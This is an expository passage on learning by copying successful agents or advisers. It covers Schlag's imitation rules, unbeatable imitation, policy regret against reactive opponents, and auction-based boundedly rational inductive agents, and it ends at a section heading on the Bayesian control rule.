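ADT and policy selection both rank candidates by beliefs about how well each would do. A simpler method is to follow the candidates that have done well so far, which needs neither an embedder nor a logical inductor. But a high payoff may have been due to luck, and it may have depended on how others reacted to whoever earned it. Economists have studied the problem of luck in models where people see what others earn. Computer scientists have studied the problem of others' reactions in models where a learner follows one adviser at a time and sees only the payoffs the learner itself receives.

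### Copying people who earned more

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) considered a population in which everyone repeatedly chooses among the same options, such as technologies or restaurants. Each option pays a random amount between fixed limits, say 0 and 1, and the amount doesn't depend on who chooses the option. After each round, each person sees what one other person chose and earned. People remember nothing from earlier rounds, and they must use the same rule for choosing whatever the options pay.

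Schlag looked for what he called improving rules, which never lower the expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the options pay and however people are spread among them. The expected payoff is an average over the whole population, so a rule can be improving even if people sometimes leave the best option.

Copying the other person whenever they earned more is the obvious rule, but it can move people towards the worse option. Suppose option A always pays 0.5, and option B pays 0.6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. A is better, because B pays only 0.36 on average. But someone with A who observes someone with B sees a higher payoff 60% of the time, while someone with B who observes someone with A sees a higher payoff only when B has paid nothing, 40% of the time. The rule therefore moves people towards B.

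Schlag's solution is to copy only people who earned more, with a probability proportional to how much more they earned. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability can equal the difference. Someone with A then switches to B with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and someone with B switches to A with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

Suppose half of a large population starts with A and half with B, and people observe each other at random. Under the proportional rule, about 81% have A after ten rounds, and the average payoff has risen from 0.43 to 0.47. If everyone instead copies whoever did better, about 89% have B after ten rounds, and the average payoff has fallen to 0.38.

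### Why the probability has to be proportional

Under an improving rule, people either keep their own option or switch to the one they observed. Trying an unobserved option could lower their expected payoff, because the observed option might be just as good as their own while every other option might be the worst possible.

We can see where proportionality comes from if B instead pays 0.6 with probability 5/6 and otherwise nothing, so that its average is 0.5, the same as A's. An improving rule can't produce net movement towards A when B is slightly better, or towards B when B is slightly worse. When their averages are equal, movement from A to B must therefore balance movement from B to A.

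In five cases out of six, B has paid 0.1 more than A, and in the sixth it has paid 0.5 less. The flows balance only if a difference of 0.5 causes five times as much net switching as a difference of 0.1. The same argument applies to other payoffs. Let F(x, y) be the probability that someone who earned x copies someone who earned y. Schlag proved that an imitative rule is improving exactly when, for any two options,

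F(x, y) − F(y, x) = σ · (y − x)

where the constant σ lies between 0 and 1/(highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff). If σ were any larger, some of the probabilities would have to exceed 1. Without known limits on payoffs, the only improving rules are therefore those that never change the average, such as never switching.

The largest permitted σ gives the greatest expected improvement in every situation, but several rules achieve it. Under one of them, people ignore the other person's payoff and switch with probability 1 minus their own payoff. In the original example, people with A switch to B with probability 0.5, and people with B switch to A with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64. The difference is 0.14 in A's favour, the same as under the proportional rule. Schlag preferred the proportional rule because it is the only one of these under which people never copy someone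 who earned less, and because it involves the least switching.

Someone who knows more about the options may not need a rule that does no harm in any situation. If luck affects every option in the same way, so that the options differ only in their averages, copying whoever did better doesn't lower the expected payoff. Copying the more successful person is the best rule when people can see each option's true average instead of a single result.

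Seeing more people doesn't make it safe to copy the top earner. In the original example, a person who observes two people with B has an 84% chance of seeing at least one payoff of 0.6. Schlag's *Which One Should I Imitate?* (1999) studies which rules lead a large population to the best option in the long run when each person observes two others. A person following an optimal rule must sometimes copy the second most successful person in the sample, but is more likely to copy the most successful one.

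### An imitator that opponents can hardly exploit

In Schlag's basic model, an option's payoff doesn't depend on whether others copy it. In a game, the person one copies may be an opponent who chooses moves to mislead the imitator. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) studied how far ahead such an opponent can get. They got the idea from an experiment in which people competed with computer programs in a simulated two-firm market. People easily beat all the programs except one that copied the more successful firm.

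In one model, two players repeat a symmetric game forever. The imitator copies the opponent's last move if it earned more than the imitator's own, and otherwise repeats its own last move. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's first move, and can plan arbitrarily far ahead.

If the game has only two moves, the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest payoff difference possible in a single round. In chicken, for example, going straight beats swerving. Once the opponent has gone straight and pulled ahead, the imitator goes straight too. The opponent then can't extend its lead, because swerving doesn't beat going straight.

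Rock-paper-scissors is different because every move loses to some other move. If the imitator starts with rock, the opponent can win every round by playing paper, then scissors against the copied paper, then rock against the copied scissors, and so on. Duersch and colleagues proved that, in a symmetric game with finitely many moves, an opponent can build an unlimited lead over some imitator exactly when the game contains a set of moves, like rock, paper and scissors, in which each move earns less than some other move in the set when the two meet.

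The published version of *Unbeatable imitation* (2012) calls the rule "imitate-if-better", which is also Schlag's name for the rule that moved people from A to B. The two results are compatible because Schlag judges the rule by how much people earn when payoffs are partly luck, while Duersch and colleagues judge it only by how far the imitator falls behind its opponent in games where the moves alone determine the payoffs.

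An imitator's total payoff can stay close to its opponent's and still be very low. In one version of chicken, when one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If the imitator swerves while its opponent goes straight, it falls 3 points behind and goes straight from then on. If the opponent also keeps going straight, both get 0 in every later round.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the same problem. Suppose the payoffs are:

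| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

An imitator that starts by defecting never cooperates, because nobody who cooperates with it earns more than it does. Against an opponent willing to cooperate, it may earn 1 a round when it could have earned 3.

Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move regardless of payoffs, is also hard to beat. An opponent who defects against it takes a lead of 5 points, but tit-for-tat then defects until the opponent cooperates, which erases that lead. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2014) identifies the symmetric two-player games in which even a very sophisticated opponent can't beat tit-for-tat. They are the exact potential games, in which a single function of the two moves changes by exactly the amount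 a player gains from changing their own move.

### Judging an adviser when the opponent reacts

Suppose a learner plays against tit-for-tat and has two advisers, "always cooperate" and "always defect". The literature calls such advisers experts, meaning policies that recommend a move in each round. The learner chooses whose recommendation to follow and sees only the payoffs it receives.

The usual test is whether the learner has sublinear regret against each adviser, so that its average shortfall disappears in the long run. Standard experts algorithms compare the learner's payoffs with what an adviser would have earned against *the same opponent moves*. This comparison makes sense if the opponent would have made those moves anyway, but an opponent playing tit-for-tat would have responded to the adviser's moves with different ones.

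Over 100 rounds, the totals are:

| What the player did | Total earned | Other adviser, same opponent's moves | Other adviser, tit-for-tat reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 104 |
| Always defect | 104 | 3 | 300 |

If each player had followed the other adviser from the start, the one who cooperated would have lost 196 points and the one who defected would have gained 196. Yet by the usual comparison, the cooperator should regret missing 200 points and the defector has nothing to regret.

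This misleads any algorithm that meets the usual standard of sublinear regret. For a given move by the opponent, defecting earns at least 1 point more than cooperating, so every round of cooperation adds at least 1 point to the learner's regret against "always defect". To keep that regret sublinear, the learner must cooperate in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's defections, and the learner's average payoff falls to 1.

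Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different measure, policy regret. Let uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the payoff in round t, which may depend on all the player's moves so far, and let X₁, X₂, … be the moves the learner actually makes. Their definitions use losses, but in terms of payoffs the two kinds of regret against always making move y are the expected values of:

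ordinary regret = Σ [ uₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) − uₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ]

policy regret = Σ [ uₜ(y, …, y) − uₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ]

Ordinary regret replaces only the current move in each round and keeps the history fixed. Arora and colleagues point out that the resulting total describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of moves while the player plays another. Policy regret replaces the whole sequence, so the opponent's reactions change too. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the embedders M and F differed in the same way, since M changed only the move and F also changed the prediction.

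A learner can also have low ordinary regret because its own moves made the alternatives worse. Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain move, the opponent responds by making every move in the next round equally bad. A learner that keeps playing that move has almost no ordinary regret, because after the first round no other move would have done better.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. It doesn't when the opponent plays tit-for-tat. For sublinear policy regret, the learner must average a payoff of at least 3 per round in the long run, which it can do only by cooperating in nearly every round, but sublinear ordinary regret requires it to defect in nearly every round.

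### Following an adviser for longer and longer

To learn how an opponent reacts to an adviser, the learner has to follow that adviser for more than one round. The Strategic Experts Algorithm, which de Farias and Megiddo present in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, does this in phases:

1. In phase i, the learner explores with probability 1/i by choosing an adviser at random. Otherwise it chooses the adviser with the highest average payoff so far.
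2. If this is the nth time it has chosen that adviser, it follows the adviser for n rounds.
3. It updates the adviser's average, using only the payoffs it received while following that adviser.

The phases have to lengthen because the first round of a phase reflects what the learner did before. Against tit-for-tat, a learner that starts to cooperate after a defection gets 0 in the first round and 3 in each later one. A learner that starts to defect after cooperating gets 5 and then 1. The average payoffs in a phase are:

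| Length of phase | Cooperating after a defection | Defecting after cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0 | 5 |
| 2 rounds | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 rounds | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10 rounds | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 rounds | 2.97 | 1.04 |

Short phases favour defection and long ones favour cooperation. An adviser's average payoff weights every round equally, so it eventually depends mostly on the long phases. The learner ends up cooperating in nearly all rounds and earns about 3 per round.

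De Farias and Megiddo proved two results. The first, which needs no assumptions about the opponent, is that with probability 1 the learner's long-run average payoff is at least as high as the average it received from any adviser while following that adviser. This is weaker than it sounds, since an adviser may have done badly only because other advisers had already provoked the opponent.

The second result compares the learner's average payoff with what it would have earned by following each adviser exclusively. It requires the opponent to be flexible, meaning that each adviser e has a value μₑ such that, whatever has happened before, following e for the next s rounds yields an average payoff close to μₑ. The expected error must be at most c/s^τ, for some constant c and some τ above 1/4. Under this condition, the learner's long-run average payoff is at least the highest μₑ. Tit-for-tat is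 flexible towards both advisers, with values of 3 and 1. A follow-up, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004), generalises the method and examines several variants.

The guarantee applies only in the limit, and the learner can take a very large number of rounds to get close to it. Suppose an opponent defects until the player has cooperated five times in a row, and then cooperates until the player next defects. This opponent is flexible, and "always cooperate" is still worth 3 a round in the long run. But if the learner tries defection first, it gets 1 a round from defecting and nothing from its first short attempts to cooperate, so from then on it cooperates only when it explores.

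If those attempts are far apart, each one begins with five rounds that give a payoff of zero. The learner has to make 12 attempts, lasting from 1 to 12 rounds, before the average payoff from cooperation rises above 1. It explores so rarely that the expected number of attempts reaches 12 only after about 40 billion phases.

### Opponents with short memories

Arora and colleagues obtained a bound for any number of rounds T by assuming that the opponent has limited memory, so the payoff in each round can depend only on the player's current move and previous m moves. For tit-for-tat, m is 1, and for the opponent who waits for five rounds of cooperation, m is 5.

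Their method takes an ordinary learning algorithm and slows it down. It divides the game into batches of τ rounds, repeats a single move throughout each batch, and gives the algorithm only the average result. For the algorithm, each batch is like one round. If its ordinary regret after J rounds is at most R(J), and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the slowed version's policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ

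whenever τ is greater than m. The first term is the algorithm's own regret over T/τ batches, multiplied by the length of a batch. The second allows for the first m rounds of each batch, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous batch. The third covers an unfinished batch at the end.

Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. Arora and colleagues balance them for EXP3, a standard algorithm that keeps a probability for each move and adjusts it according to the results. With k possible moves, the policy regret is then at most about

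(m + 1) · (7k log k)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Since T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T, the average regret goes to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs divided by 5 to fit the scale, the batch size for a million rounds is about 47. The bound guarantees an expected average of about 2.79 points against tit-for-tat and 2.36 against the opponent who waits for five rounds of cooperation. Over 1,000 rounds, it guarantees less than 1 point even against tit-for-tat, no more than always defecting would earn.

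The learner doesn't need to know m, but the guarantee gets weaker as m grows. Arora and colleagues also compare the learner only with simple alternatives, such as always making the same move or changing moves a fixed number of times. De Farias and Megiddo allow advisers whose recommendations depend on the whole history.

With advisers of that kind, the list can even include every computer program. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) describes a learner that starts with a few advisers and adds more over time. Each adviser has a weight that reflects how much the learner favours it in advance. Like de Farias and Megiddo's learner, this one follows the chosen adviser for longer and longer periods. It is computable and, in a certain asymptotic sense, does almost as well as any computable strategy.

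ADT has no comparable result for growing lists of embedders. But the error bound for Poland and Hutter's learner shrinks very slowly, like t^(−1/10), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. They note that a different argument improves the exponent to nearly −1/3, which reduces that factor to slightly more than eight.

### Reactions that never end

Opponents that are flexible or have short memories give the learner a chance to recover from mistakes. A grim-trigger opponent does not, because it cooperates until the learner defects once and then defects forever.

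Against grim trigger, "always cooperate" earns 3 a round if the player has never defected and 0 if the player has. "Always cooperate" therefore has no single value μₑ, so grim trigger isn't flexible. Its memory is also unlimited, because a defection in round 1 still matters in round 1,000,000. The strategy is still simple, since, like tit-for-tat, it needs to keep track of only one fact at a time.

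The Strategic Experts Algorithm eventually tries every adviser, so it is certain to defect. With the two constant advisers, it has about a 6% chance of not defecting in its first 100 phases. Once it defects, cooperating earns nothing, and the learner gradually switches to defecting, which earns 1 point a round. It still meets the first guarantee of de Farias and Megiddo, because "always cooperate" now earns less than defecting, but it has permanently lost 2 points a round.

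A learner that never defects would do well here. But it would do badly against an opponent who cooperates forever if the player's first move was to defect, and otherwise defects forever. Against this opponent, "always defect" earns 5 a round, while a player who started by cooperating can get at most 1 a round after that.

Before its first move, the learner has no evidence about which of the two opponents it faces. Suppose it defects on that move with probability p. Its long-run expected shortfall per round, compared with the best constant adviser, is then at least 2p points against the grim-trigger opponent and at least 4(1 − p) points against the contrary one. The larger of these bounds is smallest at p = 2/3, where both equal 4/3. Every learner therefore has linear policy regret against at least one of the two opponents.

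Arora and colleagues proved that for any learner, some adversary causes linear policy regret. In their proof, the adversary picks a move that the learner has some probability p > 0 of making first. If the learner starts with that move, the adversary imposes the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise the learner loses nothing. Over T rounds, the learner loses about pT on average, while always making some other move would have incurred no loss. Its ordinary regret is zero because changing any single later move would not have reduced its loss.

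In De Farias and Megiddo's example, the player needs a series of lucky guesses. The game is matching pennies, in which the player and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the player wins if the choices differ. The opponent has a secret sequence of heads and tails. If the player's opening moves match it, the opponent plays tails forever, and the player can win every round with heads. Otherwise the opponent keeps choosing at random. An adviser that knows the sequence would win every round after the opening, but if the sequence has 20 moves, a player who guesses has less than one chance in a million of matching it. The player can't learn the sequence from anything it sees during the opening, and it gets only one attempt.

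An adversary can also defeat a particular learner without making any single mistake fatal. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that uses the moves and losses so far to calculate the probability EXP3 would give each move, then sets each move's loss equal to that probability. With two moves, EXP3 ends up choosing at random and loses about half a unit every round. If a player always makes the same move, their average loss shrinks to zero, because EXP3 would give less and less probability to a move that kept losing. This resembles the evil problem, in which the predictor responded to what the argmax agent would do, no matter who was playing.

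## Testing hypotheses that promise rewards

An adviser's average payoff can mislead a learner even when nobody reacts to the learner, because some advisers may get easier rounds than others. Suppose a learner picks a number from a list each round and receives that number as its payoff. An adviser called Top always recommends the largest number. Another, Middling, recommends the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest if none is above 0.5. If the learner follows Top only when the numbers are 0.2 and 0.4, and Middling only when they are 0.6 and 0.9, Top averages 0.4 and Middling 0.6. Middling looks better, although its advice is not better than Top's in any round.

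Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) use an example of this kind in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* to argue that advisers should also forecast the reward. Top would promise 0.4 in the poor rounds and 0.9 in the rich ones, and would always keep its promise. The learner could then trust Top without comparing rich rounds with poor ones. Testing advisers at random would also remove the bias, but it requires randomness that the environment can't predict, and Oesterheld and his co-authors wanted a theory that works without it.

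Here, a hypothesis is an adviser that, in each round, recommends one of the available options and promises a reward between 0 and 1.

### The criterion

In round t, the agent picks one option from a finite set, which may change from round to round. It states an estimate eₜ of the option's reward, then receives the actual reward rₜ, between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define the rewards the other options would have given.

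This omission is deliberate. Suppose the first option always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option in this round and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its choice and the value of both options would always see that the option it was not taking paid more. No agent can take the best option, but an agent can still learn that it receives 0.5 whenever it takes the first option and 0 whenever it takes the second.

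The criterion has two parts. The agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run:

lim sup (T → ∞) of (1/T) · [ (e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T) ] ≤ 0

It must also cover every hypothesis on its list. The agent rejects a hypothesis h in any round where h promises more than the agent's own estimate. A test set for h is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that h recommended. If hₜ is the reward h promised in round t, its record is

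record of h up to round T = the sum of (rₜ − hₜ) over the test rounds up to T

The agent covers h if it rejects h only finitely often, or if h's record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which it rejects h. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis on its list.

Each requirement is trivial to satisfy alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, however badly it chooses, and it can cover every hypothesis by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis can promise more. To satisfy both, the agent has to earn the rewards it estimates, and it can keep its estimates low only if the hypotheses that promise more have failed when it followed them.

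### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and his co-authors meet the criterion with an auction in virtual money. In each round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent obtained.
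4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. In round n, for example, hypothesis number i might receive 1/(n · i²).

Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, so even a hypothesis that has lost everything can eventually bid again. But the allowances given to all hypotheses in round n add up to at most about 1.65/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

In the problem with the safe option and the option that gives no reward when the agent takes it, suppose the agent has two hypotheses. Steady recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 0.5, while Bold recommends the other option and promises 1. For simplicity, each receives an allowance of 1/n at the start of round n, and Steady wins ties.

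| Round | Steady's money | Bold's money | Steady's bid | Bold's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Bold | 0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Steady | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Bold | 0 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Steady | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Steady | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Bold | 0 |

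Bold loses all its money whenever it wins, then has to save its allowance until it has more than 0.5. It wins next in rounds 11, 19, 32 and 54. The gaps keep growing, and Bold wins only 12 of the first 1,000 rounds. The agent averages 0.494 over those rounds, close to the 0.5 it would get by always taking the safe option.

The auction limits overestimation because no hypothesis can go into debt. The winning bids can exceed the rewards in total only if hypotheses spend their allowance, so the agent's total overestimation can't be more than the total allowance. In the example, it comes to about 7 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.007 per round.

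The auction also covers every hypothesis. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have too little money to bid what it promises, which means less than 1 unit. But its total allowance grows without limit over time. It can only have lost that money in rounds where the agent followed it and received less than the hypothesis promised, so its record must fall without limit.

### How much computation it takes

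The set of hypotheses can be infinite, as long as a program can list them. Suppose each takes at most a constant multiple of g(t) steps to compute its recommendation and promise for round t, where g(t) grows at least as fast as the logarithm of t. Oesterheld and his co-authors proved that a BRIA for these hypotheses can run in time proportional to g(t) · q(t), where q(t) can grow as slowly as one likes, provided it is computable in the same time. The agent does this by starting with a few hypotheses and adding more over time.

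The extra factor is unavoidable if the list contains *all* hypotheses within the time limit. Suppose the agent itself ran within that limit. Some hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. It would promise more than the agent's estimate again and again, but the agent would never take the option it recommended, so it could never test it. (This argument requires infinitely many rounds with at least two options in which the agent's estimate is below 1.)

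A logical inductor built by the published method is far slower than the auction. In 2023, Oesterheld explained why to Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk. The inductor's algorithm must search for prices that balance all the traders' orders, whereas the auction only has to find the largest of a few numbers.

### What the agent is sure to earn

Suppose that in every round t the agent can efficiently identify an option and compute an amount Lₜ such that it receives at least Lₜ whenever it takes that option. Then the long-run average reward of a BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses is at least the average of Lₜ.

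Consider the hypothesis that always recommends this option and promises Lₜ. Its record can never be negative, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least Lₜ. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least as high.

When an agent chooses between five dollars and ten, following the hypothesis "take 10 and expect 1" always yields at least the promised reward. The rich trader's trick doesn't work here because an agent can't keep rejecting a hypothesis without testing it.

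A similar result covers rewards that only look random. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure payment xₜ or a bet that pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π is 1. If nothing the agent can compute predicts these digits, it should bet when xₜ is below 0.5 and take the payment when xₜ is above 0.5.

A BRIA learns to do this. The relevant hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5, say 0.49. The agent chooses when to test it, but by assumption can't pick out rounds in which the digits average anything other than 0.5. The hypothesis therefore gains about 0.01 per test, and its record ends up positive. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, similar ones that promise 0.499 or 0.4999, or the one that recommends the sure payment and promises xₜ. So in the long run, it must earn at least the larger of 0.5 and xₜ on average.

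The general theorem requires that the expected rewards be efficiently computable. It also requires that no selection rule within the agent's computing limits can pick out, from the rounds in which the agent takes the option, an infinite set whose average reward differs from the expected one. Oesterheld and colleagues proved the same guarantee for rewards that are truly random and independent.

Like ADT's guarantee, these guarantees apply only to long-run averages, so a BRIA may bet wildly on digits of π for any finite number of rounds.

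### Newcomb's problem and rare tests

If a predictor foresees every choice, an agent gets a million dollars whenever it takes one box. A hypothesis that recommends one box and promises a million is therefore accurate whenever the agent follows it, so a BRIA learns to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues note that BRIAs generally choose what evidential decision theory recommends in such problems. This fits the earlier result stated in the title of Oesterheld (2018), *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*.

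Learners that aim for sublinear regret can do much worse. In a version of the problem that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. Always taking option 1 earns 3/4, while always taking option 2 earns only 1/4. But an agent's expected regret per round against "always option 2", with the payoffs held fixed, is

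p/4 − (1 − p) · p/4 = p²/4

which goes to zero only if p does. An agent with sublinear regret therefore ends up with the lowest possible reward. A BRIA that doesn't randomise receives 3/4 whenever it takes option 1 and 1/4 whenever it takes option 2, so it learns to take option 1.

ADT needs an embedder to work out what an untried agent would earn. A BRIA needs none, because it judges a hypothesis only by what happens when it follows it. But it follows a new hypothesis for a single round at a time, and a predictor may respond to what the agent usually does. Suppose the agent has been taking one box:

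| | Predictor foresees each choice | Predictor knows only the agent's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | about $1,000,000 |
| Agent tests taking both | $1,000 | about $1,001,000 |

With a predictor that knows only habits, the test gives the wrong impression of what taking both boxes every day would earn.

Suppose that, in Appel's version of Agent Simulates Predictor, some hypothesis can compute p, the market's probability that the agent takes action 1. In every round, it can recommend action 2 and promise exactly what that action pays, 1,000 + 1,000,000p dollars, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By the theorem about known rewards, a BRIA must earn at least that much on average, which it can do only by taking action 2 in nearly every round. As the market's predictions adjust to this, p falls towards zero, and the agent is left with about 1,000 dollars a round.

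The agent with forced exploration ended up there for the same reason. If it has the right embedder, ADT's argmax agent avoids this by comparing whole agents.

### Games between such agents

Suppose two BRIAs play the same game every round, and each one's list includes the hypotheses that recommend one fixed move and promise one fixed reward every round. In the long run, each BRIA then averages at least the reward it could guarantee by always making the same move. In Appel's game of chicken, swerving gives a reward of 0.8 whatever the other driver does, so two BRIAs average at least 0.8 each. ADT with the embedders Copy and Delusion averaged 0.729.

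Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that the criterion allows almost any outcome above this minimum. If a set of frequencies for the possible pairs of moves gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, then some pair of BRIAs plays the game with long-run frequencies as close to these as one likes.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting. The theorem allows two BRIAs to cooperate in nearly every round and average almost 3 each. It equally allows a less fair result, in which both cooperate in about 40% of rounds and only the first player cooperates in the rest, giving the first player an average of about 1.2 and the second about 4.2.

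The proof works by controlling when the agents test hypotheses. Suppose both agents cooperate in 94% of rounds and always estimate 2. In the other 6%, they take turns testing, and the agent that isn't testing defects. The hypothesis "defect and expect 5" promises more than the agent's estimate, so the agent has to test it. But every test is against a defector, so the agent earns only 1 and the hypothesis's record drops by 4. If the agents spend equal time testing each move, they average 2.925, well above their estimates.

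This resembles the usual theory of repeated games, except that players in that theory cooperate because they fear later punishment, while a BRIA tries to maximise only its current reward. These agents keep cooperating because neither ever tests defection in a round where the other cooperates and defection would yield a reward of 5.

The theorem therefore shows only that agents that are rational by this standard can cooperate. The two agents in the proof share a schedule of tests, and nothing in the criterion leads separately designed agents to adopt a shared schedule. Under the auction, an agent follows whichever hypothesis bids most, without checking whether its opponent is ready to punish it.

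Identical copies cooperate more easily. If both run the same auction with the same hypotheses and no randomness, they always make the same move, so cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. Oesterheld told Filan that such copies converge to cooperation. Cooperation can break down if a hypothesis can defect in rounds unrelated to the other player's choices, for example by checking the colour of a pixel that only its own agent sees.

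In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were fairly simple and weren't designed to coordinate across agents. Under different assumptions, another version of the paper derives a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. Oesterheld was still unsure whether agents could learn to cooperate without being carefully tuned to be near copies of each other.

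### The price of testing

A BRIA learns only from advice it follows, so it must sometimes follow bad advice. Suppose an option is always available, and a hypothesis recommends it in every round and promises a reward of 1. Unless the agent's estimate is 1 in all but finitely many rounds, the agent must test this hypothesis infinitely often, however low the option's rewards are.

In the interview, Oesterheld contrasted this with forecasting. One can ignore a forecaster, check later whether the forecasts were right, and start listening if they were. But someone who ignores advice to exercise more never finds out whether it would have helped. A logical inductor can likewise give a new trader a stake so small that it barely moves the prices, while an agent either takes a recommended option or doesn't.

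The tests become rarer, so the agent can settle on a choice in nearly all rounds, but it never settles completely. A BRIA betting on coin tosses, where the right probability is always one half, will still occasionally act on every other probability. Oesterheld and colleagues hoped that a modified criterion might also give the agent coherent probabilities like those of a logical inductor, but left the question open.

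How quickly a BRIA learns depends partly on when a good hypothesis first has enough money to win. Larger allowances let it win sooner, but they also give bad hypotheses more money, so the agent follows bad hypotheses for more rounds after it has found the good one.

The theorems don't account for harm to later rounds. If one option permanently reduced all future rewards to zero, an agent that tested it could still meet the criterion, because no option would give any reward after that. Similarly, in an example from the interview, a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 rounds, and a BRIA should still learn to take it.

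### Auctions for plans that take many steps

If decisions come in fixed-length episodes with a single reward at the end, we can treat a whole plan as one option, as with ADT, and the theorems apply unchanged. For decisions that never start over, Oesterheld suggested that hypotheses could promise the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, and the auction could pay the winners gradually as those rewards arrived. He thought this would probably work but hadn't analysed it in detail.

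Another bidder may interrupt a good plan. If a hypothesis has a plan that takes 100 rounds, a reckless rival might outbid it in round 50 and ruin the plan. The hypothesis should therefore bid less at the start, so it may never get to begin.

A different kind of market rewards the preparation. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) place BRIAs in a tradition of learning systems in which small programs bid for the right to act, including John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine". In their version, the winner of each auction pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, collects any reward, and receives the next winner's bid.

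The machine from earlier has a right button that pays only 0.1 but raises the left button's next payoff from 0.5 to 1. If there are just two rounds, a program that presses left first collects 0.5 and can sell the second round for up to 0.5, making at most 1 in total. A program that presses right first collects 0.1 but can sell the second round for up to 1, making up to 1.1 in total. With enough competition in the second round, pressing right first earns more.

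This requires competition. Suppose a coin toss after the first round determines whether the second round is worth 0.9 or 0.1, and the current owner values it at the average of 0.5 because it can't see the result. A single rival that can see the result will offer 0.51 after a good toss and nothing after a bad one. If the owner has to sell to the highest bidder, it gets 0.51 after a good toss and 0.1 after a bad one, an average of 0.305, so it should bid less for the first round than the plan is worth. If several rivals could see the result, the price after a good toss would rise towards 0.9.

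In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), policies bid for control for a fixed number of steps, in auctions where either the winner alone or every bidder pays. A policy stands to gain the difference between holding control for the next interval and losing it. Fixed intervals let a winner finish a short plan before another policy can outbid it, but they also make a policy with a better plan wait for the next auction.

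## Inferring which agent to copy, and mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A learner can also choose whom to copy without comparing payoffs. It starts with a probability for each candidate policy, updates these probabilities on what it sees, and acts as a likely candidate would. For example, it may draw a candidate at random using the current probabilities and make that candidate's move. But a learner that also acts can easily update on the wrong things, such as its own actions.

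### Learning from one's own moves

Suppose two candidates are equally likely to be the right one to copy. The first goes left with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The learner draws one of them at random and goes left. If it counts this move as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(first | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The learner's belief in the first candidate has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, although it has learned only how its own random choice came out. In the next round it goes left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a second move to the left would raise its belief to about 0.99. Over many rounds, its moves follow the same pattern as if a coin toss at the start had picked one candidate to make all of them. The learner therefore becomes almost certain of one candidate, and is equally likely to settle on either.

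The rise to 0.9 would be correct if the learner had watched someone else go left and knew that this person was following the right policy. The learner's own move is different because the learner chose it without knowing which policy was right. It should treat the move as an intervention, a term from the study of causation for setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. The move then has the same probability whichever candidate is right, so that probability cancels out of Bayes' rule:

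P(first | do(left)) = 0.5

### The Bayesian control rule

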